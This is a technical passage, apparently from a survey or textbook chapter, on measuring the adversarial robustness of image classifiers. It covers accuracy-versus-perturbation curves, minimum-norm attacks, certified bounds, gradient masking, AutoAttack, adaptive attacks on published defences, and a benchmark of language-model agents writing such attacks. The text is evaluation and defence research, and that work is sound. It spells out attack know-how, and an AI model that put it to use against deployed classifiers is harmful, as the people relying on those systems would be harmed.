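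The shape can also change if the class boundary is curved. Göpfert and colleagues place points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola that separates two classes. The ℓ2 curve then drops from full accuracy straight to zero at ε = 1. The points' ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances from the parabola vary, so the curves for those norms fall in several steps. A tester who needs a neural network's curve for a second norm has to measure it separately.

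### Attacking the model at each budget

The first construction uses an attack with a fixed budget, such as PGD, and works through the budgets in increasing order.

1. Choose a grid of budgets that starts at 0, for example every whole multiple of 1/255 up to 16/255.
2. Classify the clean images and assign a distance of 0 to each one that the model gets wrong.
3. At the next budget on the grid, attack every image that does not yet have a distance.
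4. Wherever the attack causes an error, record the current budget as the distance of that image.
5. Plot the share of images that still have no distance, and return to step 3 until the grid ends.

Step 3 skips images that the classifier already got wrong under attack at a smaller budget. This saves computation, and the images count as misclassified at all larger budgets even if a new attack would fail. Without this rule the curve can rise, as it did for Inception v3 under a single-step attack. The uncorrected figures, which require running the attack on the skipped images too, are also worth keeping because a rise is a sign that the attack is weak.

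The attack's step size has to grow with the budget. Dong and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.15ε each, for a total of 3ε, which is enough to cross the permitted range at any budget.

The same experiments used a binary search for each image instead of a common grid. The search starts with a budget at which the attack fails and a larger one at which it succeeds, tries the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the outcome changes. For the image with a distance of 14 in the example above, the search could start from 0 and 16. The attack fails at 8, fails at 12, succeeds at 14 and fails at 13, so four runs locate the distance to the nearest 1/255. The grid would have needed 14 runs.

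Binary search works reliably only if the attack succeeds at every budget above the smallest successful one, which is often not the case for FGSM. In the previous section's example of overshoot, the wrong class leads only for steps between 0.01 and 0.03, so a search that starts at 0.04 fails there and may record the image as safe. For FGSM, Dong's group first used a line search, which tries budgets in sequence until one succeeds, and then refined the result by binary search. With increments of 0.008, the line search would fail at 0.008 and succeed at 0.016, and the binary search would then converge to 0.01.

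### Measuring distances with a minimum-norm attack

The second construction uses a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The tester runs the attack once on each image and records the size of the perturbation it finds as that image's distance. Images that the model already gets wrong have a distance of 0, and images for which the attack finds no error have an infinite distance. The tester then sorts the distances and raises a threshold ε from 0. Accuracy drops by 1/n each time ε reaches the distance of one of the n images. The tester doesn't need to choose a grid of ε values, and the curve cannot rise as ε increases.

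A distance found in this way can be too long but never too short, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. If the attack finds a distance of 10 instead of 7 for the sixth image in the example, the accuracy at ε = 8 becomes 50% instead of 40%.

**DeepFool** treats the network as linear around the current image. It estimates the distance to each wrong class's boundary by dividing the gap between that class's logit and the true class's logit by the norm of the difference between their gradients. As in the linear case, this is the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ distance and the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 distance. The attack moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients, and repeats until the prediction changes.

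The overshoot example shows how this works when the image can move only along one line. The right class leads by 0.3 − 40t + 1000t², and the boundary is at t = 0.01. At the clean image the lead falls at a rate of 40, so the first step is 0.3/40 = 0.0075. The lead there is 0.056 and falls at a rate of 25, so the second step adds 0.00225. The third step brings the total to 0.009997. The steps approach the boundary without crossing it, so implementations of DeepFool push the image slightly further than the formula requires.

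Each DeepFool step moves the image toward the boundary that looks nearest at that moment, so the total perturbation may not be the smallest possible. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, Dong and colleagues measured a median distance of 0.040 with DeepFool, a third longer than the 0.030 they measured using the basic iterative method with binary search. At 8/255, the network still classified 56.5% of the images correctly under DeepFool and 48.3% under the iterative method, so DeepFool missed adversarial examples within that budget for at least 8% of the images.

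**The Carlini–Wagner attack** turns the search into a single minimisation. For the ℓ2 norm it looks for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(f_y(x′) − max f_k(x′), 0),

where f_y is the logit of the true class and the inner maximum runs over all wrong classes k. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is a penalty for as long as the true class leads, and it vanishes once a wrong class catches up. The constant c sets the balance between them. An optimiser called Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, does the minimising.

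Suppose the true class leads by 0.5 and the lead shrinks by 2 per unit of the perturbation's ℓ2 length r. The attack minimises r² + c · max(0.5 − 2r, 0), and the decision boundary lies at r = 0.25. With c = 0.1 the minimum is at r = 0.1, where the true class still leads by 0.3, so the attack fails. Any c of at least 0.25 puts the minimum on the boundary. With a real network and a limited number of steps, the penalty can dominate if c is too large, leaving the perturbation longer than necessary. The attack therefore runs a binary search for a small c that still produces an error. Risse and colleagues used this attack for their ℓ2 curves and PGD for their ℓ∞ curves.

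**The fast minimum-norm attack**, which Maura Pintor and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts the perturbation budget as it runs. Each iteration takes a gradient step and projects the result onto the current budget, much as PGD does. If the new image is misclassified, the attack shrinks the budget; if it is still classified correctly, the attack enlarges it. These adjustments get smaller during the run, so the budget settles near the distance to the decision boundary. The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it found. One run roughly replaces a binary search over ε with PGD, and there is no constant c to tune.

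Biggio and Roli object to using minimal perturbations to evaluate security. They argue that minimal perturbations support guarantees only about an average level of perturbation, not the worst case, so the tester should look for the most confident error at each budget. This is a fair criticism of papers that report only an average distance. If half of a model's images have a distance of 1/255 and half have 11/255, the average is 6/255, but accuracy is only 50% at ε = 4/255. The criticism is weaker if the tester keeps the distance of every image, because the sorted distances then determine the accuracy at every budget.

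Confident errors do have the practical advantage of being harder to undo. A minimal perturbation ends almost on the class boundary, so rounding the pixels to 8 bits can be enough to restore the correct label. The 2013 evasion paper similarly noted that a detector's operator could defeat such attacks by moving the decision threshold slightly. Saving each perturbed image in its final format and classifying it again shows whether the error remains.

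The tester can also combine the two constructions by taking, for each image, the shortest distance that any of the attacks found. The resulting curve can lie well below the curve for each separate attack. If one attack fools the classifier on the first five of ten images at some budget and another fools it on the last five, each alone gives an accuracy of 50%, but together they reduce it to zero.

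### Choices that change the picture

The same distances can produce plots that look quite different. The vertical axis may show accuracy, error or attack success rate. Error is simply 1 minus accuracy, and Göpfert and colleagues plot it, so their "robustness curves" rise with ε. The success rate of an untargeted attack usually has a different denominator. Dong and colleagues divide by the number of images that the model classified correctly before the attack, though for targeted attacks they divide by all the images. If clean errors remain errors, then

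accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − untargeted success rate).

In the ten-image example at ε = 8, accuracy under attack is 0.9 × (1 − 5/9) = 0.4. Plotting the attack's success rate instead of accuracy can reverse the ranking of two models. A model with a clean accuracy of 50% and an attack success rate of 40% has an accuracy under attack of 30%. A second model with a clean accuracy of 80% and a success rate of 55% has an accuracy under attack of 36%. The first model looks better by success rate, but the second looks better by accuracy. Accuracy over all the images is the better default because it includes any clean accuracy lost through the defence.

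A related choice is whether to count mistakes or changes of prediction. Göpfert's group define a "margin curve" as the share of inputs whose prediction can change within ε, whether or not it was originally correct. The curve is always zero at ε = 0. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 picture "cat" never changes its prediction, so its margin curve is perfect, but its accuracy is 10% at every budget. The margin curve is useful for studying a model's stability but should not replace accuracy.

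#### Units and grid spacing

The horizontal axis should be labelled with the scale of the pixel values. A budget of 8 on values from 0 to 255 is the same as a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, on values from 0 to 1. Many networks also expect normalised inputs, so the budget must be rescaled to match. If the preparation code divides the pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25, a change of 8/255 in the picture becomes a change of about 0.125 in the input. A tester who applies a budget of 0.031 directly to the normalised values is testing a change of only about 2/255 in the picture.

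Image size also matters for ℓ2 budgets. Dong and colleagues divided the ℓ2 length of the perturbation by the square root of the number of values in the image, because the ImageNet models in their comparison took inputs of different sizes. Their budget of √0.001, about 0.032, is therefore a root-mean-square change per value. It equals an ordinary ℓ2 length of 12.3 for a 224 × 224 colour image and 16.4 for a 299 × 299 one.

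A coarse grid of budgets hides detail in the curve. With budgets of 0, 4, 8 and 16 in the ten-image example, a straight line between the last two points gives an accuracy of 25% at 12, but the true value is 20%. Errors can be larger with real models. The undefended CIFAR-10 network in Dong's comparison had a median distance of 0.002 under the basic iterative method, about half of 1/255, so most of its decline occurs before the first nonzero point on a grid of whole multiples of 1/255. Such distances are possible only while the image is in floating-point form. An 8-bit file cannot store half a level, so for such files that grid misses nothing under the ℓ∞ norm.

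The grid should also have several points on either side of the budget used in training, so that the plot can show any change in slope there. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two models trained at ε = 0.1, one on MNIST and one on pictures of clothing in the same format, changed slope at about that budget. They suggest that the training may have pushed the class boundaries just past the budget without making the models more robust in general.

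#### Sample size and range

Because the test images are a sample, chance can raise or lower a measured curve. With n images and an accuracy of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). When accuracy is near 50%, the 95% interval is about ±10 points for 100 images, ±3 points for 1,000 and ±1 point for 10,000. Dong's group used all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 but a random 1,000 from ImageNet, so small differences between their ImageNet curves may be due to chance.

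The tester should use the same images at every budget, since a fresh sample at each point could make the curve rise by chance. Using the same images for two models also makes comparing them more precise. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, only the first model withstands the attack on 60 and only the second on 30. The first model leads by 3 points, with a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points. With separate samples of 1,000 images and accuracies near 50%, the interval would be about ±4.4 points, and the same lead would be inconclusive.

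The horizontal axis should extend until accuracy reaches zero. If the plot for the ten images stopped at 8/255, a reader could not tell whether the remaining 40% would fail at 9/255 or at 90/255. Iterative white-box attacks eventually reduced the accuracy of all eight CIFAR-10 models in Dong's comparison to zero. A curve that levels off far above zero at very large budgets usually indicates that the attack failed, which the next section discusses. The far end of the curve is less informative about security, because perturbations of that size may change what the picture shows.

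### Accuracy against the number of steps

A second, similar-looking kind of plot keeps ε fixed and shows accuracy against the number of attack steps, or against the number of queries if the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. Dong and colleagues drew both kinds for each model. In the second kind, they fixed ε for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet, and labelled the horizontal axis "attack strength". Biggio and Roli use that phrase for the size of the perturbation, so readers have to check what it refers to in each paper.

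When ε is fixed, the true robust accuracy is a horizontal line on a plot of accuracy against attack steps. If the tester keeps every success found earlier, more steps can only bring the measured accuracy down towards that line. Any decline in this plot therefore comes from the search finding more adversarial examples, whereas a decline as ε increases reflects both the model and the search.

Dong's group consider a defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 attack steps more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10, although both have a worst-case accuracy of zero. This difference matters little against a white-box attacker, since extra steps take little computation. It matters more against an attacker who has to query a remote service, because the operator can limit the number of queries.

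Random self-ensemble, one of the CIFAR-10 defences, shows how misleading a plateau in this plot could be. It adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was still 79.7% after NES, an attack that estimates gradients from up to 20,000 queries. The basic iterative method, with white-box access and an average over the random gradients, lowered it to 23.5%. The randomness had made the NES gradient estimates unreliable, and more NES queries might have changed the 79.7% very little.

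## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

The figures of 79.7% and 23.5% for random self-ensemble came from two attacks on the same model. A measured accuracy curve lies on or above the true one, so a high curve can mean either that few adversarial examples exist or that the search missed them, and repeating the same attack cannot show which. A mathematical proof can settle the question for some models at small perturbation budgets. In other cases, the tester has to look for signs that the search failed and then search differently.

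### Bounding the curve from below

A certificate for an image is a proof that no perturbation smaller than some size r changes the model's prediction. If rᵢ is the certified size for image i, the certified accuracy is

C(ε) = (1/n) × the number of images i that the model classifies correctly and for which rᵢ > ε.

Then C(ε) ≤ R(ε) ≤ R_A(ε), so the true curve runs between the certified one and the measured one.

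Randomised smoothing, one way to obtain certificates for large networks, turns an ordinary network into a new classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies of the image, and returns the class with the most votes. Suppose the winning class gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

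r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula is easiest to see for a flat class boundary. If the image lies at distance d from the boundary, a noisy copy stays on the right side with probability Φ(d/σ), and solving p = Φ(d/σ) for d gives the formula. For a base network with any other boundary and the same p, the smoothed classifier's boundary is at least this far away.

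With σ = 0.25, a vote share of 0.9 certifies a radius of 0.32 and a share of 0.99 certifies 0.58. The tester has to estimate the true vote share p from a finite number of votes, so the guarantee holds with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. If all of 1,000 noisy copies agree, p is at least 0.993 at that confidence and the radius is 0.62. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 0.95. With this σ and 100,000 copies, the certified curve therefore drops to zero at 0.95, however robust the model is. A larger σ extends the curve but makes the noisy pictures harder to classify. Covering an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would require a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

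Suppose a certificate covers 40 of 100 test images at some budget, and an attack leaves 65 correctly classified. The true robust accuracy is between 40% and 65%. For the 25 images in between, the tester has neither a proof nor a counterexample, though a better attack or a tighter proof could settle some of them. A low certified curve is therefore not evidence that a model is weak. The gap tends to stay wide on photographs because the radii that smoothing certifies are typically smaller than perturbations people cannot see, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes. Carlini and colleagues add that a proof of this kind covers only the images tested.

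On MNIST, the lower bound from a proof and the upper bound from attacks can nearly meet. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a network trained for provable guarantees. The proof gave a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3, and the attacks reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value is known to within 0.64 percentage points. The network's designers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%. Few image classifiers have a proof this tight, and for the rest only the upper bound is available.

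### How a model can hide its adversarial examples

The most common reason for a misleading upper bound is gradient masking, in which the local gradient gives an attack no useful direction although adversarial examples exist nearby. Changing the scale of the logits is enough to produce it. Take the picture of a cat with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck, and multiply the network's logits by 1,000. The prediction stays the same for every possible image, so the true curve does too. But the probability of "cat" is now 1 to within the computer's precision and the other two probabilities round to 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

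(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + the sum of p_k · ∇z_k over the wrong classes k,

where z denotes a logit and p a probability. Every coefficient in this expression is now zero, and PGD does not move. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD became effective once they divided the logits by a constant.

Some models learn to mask their gradients during training, as in the catastrophic overfitting of single-step adversarial training, covered in a later section. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish three kinds of "obfuscated gradients", their term for masking that results from a defence's design, whether or not the designers intended it.

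Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the defence has no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, every value between 0.6 and 0.7 becomes six ones and four zeros. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. But a change of 8/255 can raise a value of 0.68 above 0.7 and change the code.

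Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, switches off random units in every layer, so the gradient from one pass is computed on a different network from the one used in the next pass.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence chains many computations, because differentiating through the chain multiplies many factors. The product of a thousand factors of 0.9, for example, is about 10⁻⁴⁶. PixelDefend creates such a chain by moving each image towards a nearby one with higher probability under a generative model before classifying it.

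Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 machine-learning conference ICLR, all with unproven claims of white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They attacked these seven by replacing the component that obscured the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or by averaging the gradient over the defence's randomness. The attacks defeated six defences completely and one partly, within each paper's own threat model. The table gives the cases for which they state an earlier figure.

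| Defence | Kind of obfuscation | Dataset | Earlier accuracy under attack | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations such as image quilting | Shattered | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% of images first classified correctly | 0% |
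| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Stochastic activation pruning, which its designers had tested only with single gradient steps, also fell to 0% accuracy. The attack only partly broke Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' model kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, and a related method kept 15% at ε = 0.015, close to the 16% originally reported.

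Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the model less robust, despite its published accuracy of 80%. Under stronger attacks, the combined model was less accurate than a model with adversarial training alone, which kept 47%. The combined model had trained on adversarial examples from an attack that the encoding weakened, so it never learned to withstand stronger ones.

### Warning signs

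A reader can often spot masking in a defence's own published results. Carlini's and Athalye's groups both list symptoms to look for. Most are violations of an inequality that would hold if every attack searched perfectly, so a violation means that at least one attack did not.

A model's accuracy under a multi-step attack such as PGD should be no higher than under a single-step attack such as FGSM, because a perfect multi-step search would include the single step among its options. If FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD does, PGD has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the loss at each step of the attack on a single image. The loss should rise at most steps, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

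White-box attacks should beat black-box ones, since an attacker who has the weights can always ignore them. Thermometer encoding failed this test in its original evaluation. The white-box attack left the adversarially trained version at 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples transferred from a different model left it at 67%. Random guessing should not beat a gradient attack either. If 100,000 random perturbations within the budget produce an error on an image where PGD found none, PGD has missed an adversarial example.

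This comparison should be made image by image. Suppose a gradient attack fools a model on 60 of 100 images and a gradient-free attack fools it on 50. The gradient attack has the higher success rate, as expected, but if it failed on 20 of those 50 images, at least 20 of its 40 failures were not due to robustness. The test can miss failed attacks on randomised models such as random self-ensemble, because these models also defeat most gradient-free attacks.

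Accuracy should fall as the budget grows, and with an unlimited budget it should reach zero, because the attacker can then replace the picture with one of another class. If the curve levels off above zero, the attack is failing. ℓ∞ attacks can be checked at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every test image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives that grey image one label, so only images of that class can count as correct. With equally many test images in each class, the true robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is therefore at most 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. A measured accuracy of 40% on CIFAR-10 would prove that the attack had missed errors on at least 30% of the images. The tester needs to classify only one extra picture to make this check.

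MNIST has a similar limit for the ℓ2 norm. According to Carlini and colleagues, the median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so a reported median robustness above 9 cannot be correct.

Accuracy should also level off as the number of steps increases. If it is still falling, the last figure overstates the model's robustness. A simple test is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. A plateau doesn't prove that the attack has done as well as it could, however. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off after a few iterations at a loss well below the highest attainable.

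These signs are good grounds for distrusting a defence, but their absence does not establish that it works. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", since an ineffective defence could pass every item and some of the strongest known defences do not.

Maura Pintor and colleagues automated part of this diagnosis in 2022. Their "indicators of attack failure" check the attack's run as well as its final result. They flag, for example, gradients that are zero or unstable and runs that stop while the loss is still improving. They also detect when the search finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that the model classifies correctly. Each indicator points to a particular repair, which a suspicious accuracy figure alone cannot do.

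### AutoAttack

Many testers ran only PGD, often with a poorly chosen step size or loss. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove those choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

The first is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at set points in the run. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far.

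The second component is Auto-PGD with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. In its untargeted form, the difference of logits ratio is

−(z_y − the largest wrong logit) / (the largest logit − the third largest).

For the cat picture this gives −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the result, so the gradient no longer disappears. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

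The third, the targeted fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), is a minimum-norm attack and aims at the same nine classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. Both existed before AutoAttack, and Croce and Hein chose them because they fail in different circumstances from PGD.

AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 published models with no random component, and for the other model the difference was 0.03 points. Accuracy dropped by more than 10 points for 13 of the models and by more than 30 points for 8. It also dropped by more than 10 points for seven of nine randomised defences, which needed slightly modified versions of the attacks. Models trained on PGD examples mostly lost a few points. For example, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues went from a reported 47.0% to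 44.0%. The large drops were mostly among defences with less conventional ideas.

Different attacks can give very different accuracies for the same model, which is why it helps to use several. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% under Auto-PGD with the logit ratio. Across the 49 models, accuracy under cross-entropy Auto-PGD was up to 89 points higher than under the strongest of the four attacks. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, while the gap for logit-ratio Auto-PGD was never more than 12 points. Someone who ran only one of the other three attacks could have greatly overestimated some model's robustness.

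AutoAttack remains a common standard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs the same four attacks on 1,024 images at several budgets. Each run covers only one budget, and the next section describes ensembles built for whole curves. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

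### Attacks designed for one defence

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, so a designer can build a defence, even unintentionally, against which all four work badly. To create an adaptive attack, the tester instead studies the completed defence, forms a hypothesis about why ordinary attacks fail on it, and designs an attack accordingly.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, using tools that were already well known. The original testers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks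 "cannot be automated".

One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs survive, so the loss jumps between plateaus and the gradient on one plateau gives no information about the next. The designers claimed an accuracy of 13.1% for an ordinary network with this defence and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. An attack that averaged gradients over many points around the image smoothed out the jumps and reduced these accuracies to 0% and 0.16% respectively. The original evaluation used 20 to 40 attack steps without restarts. It also lacked an accuracy-versus-perturbation plot, and Tramèr's group said this omission made the masking harder to spot.

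On another network from the same k-winners-take-all paper, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%. That would have disproved the original claim, but the network would still have seemed somewhat robust. Square Attack alone lowered accuracy to 20.4%, while the better of the two Auto-PGD attacks lowered it only to 32.3% and FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack is a black-box attack and the others are white-box, so its better result was a reason to keep testing.

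Another of the thirteen defences tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the input and rejecting it if the logits shifted too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. PGD produces unusually confident errors, while minimum-norm attacks produce errors unusually close to the class boundary. Such a detector can flag both as abnormal. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for perturbed images whose logits resembled those of an ordinary picture from another class. The final version of this attack fooled the classifier every time without being detected once. More steps or restarts for PGD would not have achieved this, because PGD was maximising the wrong quantity. AutoAttack has the same limitation with any defence that does more than return a class.

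### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A recent dispute shows that a defence can do well under AutoAttack and still be weak. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a classifier that takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network, using a rule called CrossMax that discounts the most confident predictions. Attacks on the model changed images in ways people could interpret, such as adding cat-like features when the target was "cat". Fort and Lakshminarayanan described this as a side-effect of robustness. The defence needed no adversarial training, and its results were close to the best known.

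In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with the released code and attacked it at ε = 8/255 on 100 test images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Best combination of adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

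Plain PGD with many steps was already a stronger attack than AutoAttack. The largest further gain on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a copy of the model that used a simple average instead of CrossMax, then using the resulting adversarial images against the real model. This shows that CrossMax had been masking gradients. With 100 images, the standard error is about 3 points, far too small to explain a 51-point difference.

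Two existing tests had already suggested a problem with the original evaluation. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, mostly caused by the defence's randomness. Zhang and colleagues also applied a test by Zimmermann and colleagues that checks the attack instead of the model. The tester retrains the last layer so that every input is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack from the original evaluation. If the attack doesn't find an example, the attack is at fault. The original attack found these examples in only 60% of cases.

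The interpretable perturbations turned out to be weak evidence of robustness. Many robust models have them, but an earlier defence called ME-Net had already shown that a model can have them without being robust.

The first version of this re-evaluation incorrectly reported a robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the result to a programming error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget of 8/255 from the output of the previous round instead of from the original image. The perturbation reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could grow to 160/255. The inequality R(ε) ≤ R_A(ε) applies only to permitted perturbations, so an attack that exceeds the budget can push the measured curve below the true one. Zhang's group corrected the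 error and now saves the attacked images to disk, where a separate program checks them against the original defence and data. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

Fort reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the model, which is compatible with 13.6% for the released one. Both figures are far below 48%. He also questions whether all the remaining errors should count. At a lecture he showed two successfully attacked pictures, and the audience, choosing from a short list of classes, agreed with the model that a house was a road and a sea was a mountain. If people change their answers too, the original label may no longer be right. The objection is sound in principle, but two pictures with a restricted choice of answers are not enough to estimate how often this happens, and some of the perturbations Zhang's group found had no visible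 meaning.

### Can the adaptive step be automated?

A careful adaptive evaluation takes an expert's time, and far more people propose defences than re-examine them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on large language models could do these evaluations. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 tidied-up versions from a self-study course. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images and had to write an attack. It succeeded if the attack cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

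The best agent on the published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences (21%) and 13 of the 24 course exercises. An agent with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but only about 13% of the published defences. Much of the difficulty came from the software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow. Obfuscated gradients were the other obstacle. The agents could follow a misleading gradient but never correctly identified a way to repair it, a task that AutoAttack also leaves to the tester. These results date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what later models can do.

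## Comparing defences by whole curves

Once several different attacks find similar values for the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each image, the measured curve is probably close to the true one and worth comparing with those of other defences. If one defence's curve is higher at every perturbation budget, that defence is more robust. But curves often cross, and then the choice of defence depends on which budgets matter.

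### Reading one curve

A curve starts at the clean accuracy. If a defence lowers this from 95% to 85%, the model misclassifies one more image in ten even without an attack.

The slope between two budgets is the share of images that become misclassified per unit of added budget. Model A is the ten-image model from earlier, with distances of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 12, 14 and 20 in units of 1/255. Its accuracy falls from 90% at ε = 0 to 60% at 4/255, a loss of 7.5 points per 1/255. Between 8/255 and 16/255 it falls from 40% to 10%, or 3.75 points per 1/255. A steep stretch means many images have similar distances, so an attacker with a slightly larger budget could make the model misclassify many more of them.

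Slopes differ widely between real defences. Among the small CIFAR-10 networks that Risse and colleagues compared, one with adversarial training fell from 62% accuracy at a perturbation of 1/255 to 32% at 4/255, losing 10 points per 1/255. A network trained with a provable defence fell only from 57% to 43% over the same range, losing less than 5 points per 1/255.

The curve reaches zero at the largest distance of any image. A single image determines this point, so it can vary a lot between test samples, and it may lie at a budget where no classifier could do well. Risse's group found that the closest two images of different classes in a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images were an ℓ∞ distance of 0.27 (69/255) apart. They conclude that any classifier has to trade accuracy against robustness from about that budget. The limit is half as large, because the picture midway between the two images is within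 0.135 (34/255) of both, and a classifier can give it only one label. The same calculation gives limits of 0.44 for MNIST and 0.035 (about 9/255) for a set of German traffic signs. The usual budget of 8/255 is well below the limit for CIFAR-10 but close to it for the traffic signs.

### Two curves that cross

Suppose Model B has distances of 0, 0, 0, 6, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 on ten images.

| ε (in 1/255) | Accuracy of Model A | Accuracy of Model B |
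|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% |
| 4 | 60% | 70% |
| 8 | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 30% | 10% |
| 16 | 10% | 0% |

Model A is more accurate below 2/255, and the two are level from there to 3/255. Model B then leads until 10/255, where it misclassifies three more images, and Model A leads from that point on. A tester who reports only ε = 8/255 would recommend Model B, which leads there by 20 points, while one who reports only 16/255 would recommend Model A.

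Risse and colleagues found similar reversals among four robust training methods on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training ranked first at a perturbation size of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255, where its accuracy was 8% and the next network's was 9%. The provable defence rose from third place to first. All three perturbation sizes are within the range that papers normally use for this dataset.

They also proved that there is no general limit to the number of such reversals. For any two finite lists of budgets with no value in common, they can construct a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier wins at every budget on the first list and the other wins at every budget on the second. The data are artificial, and real curves seem to cross only a few times, but the proof shows that a classifier that leads at 4/255 and 8/255 does not necessarily lead at 6/255.

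A crossing under one norm may also disappear under another. Changing the norm stretches a linear classifier's curve by a factor that depends on the classifier's weights, so two curves can stretch by different amounts. Risse's group describe two linear classifiers whose curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞.

Unnoticed crossings can produce contradictory conclusions about which designs are robust. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites two benchmarks from 2021. One found Transformers, a newer type of network, more robust than convolutional networks, and the other found no advantage. The paper attributes the conflict to the benchmarks' different budgets. Dong and colleagues observed that the order of two defences can also change with the number of attack steps. In that case, at least one of the attacks had not converged,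 and the remedy is to run it for longer.

### Area, median and accuracy at one budget

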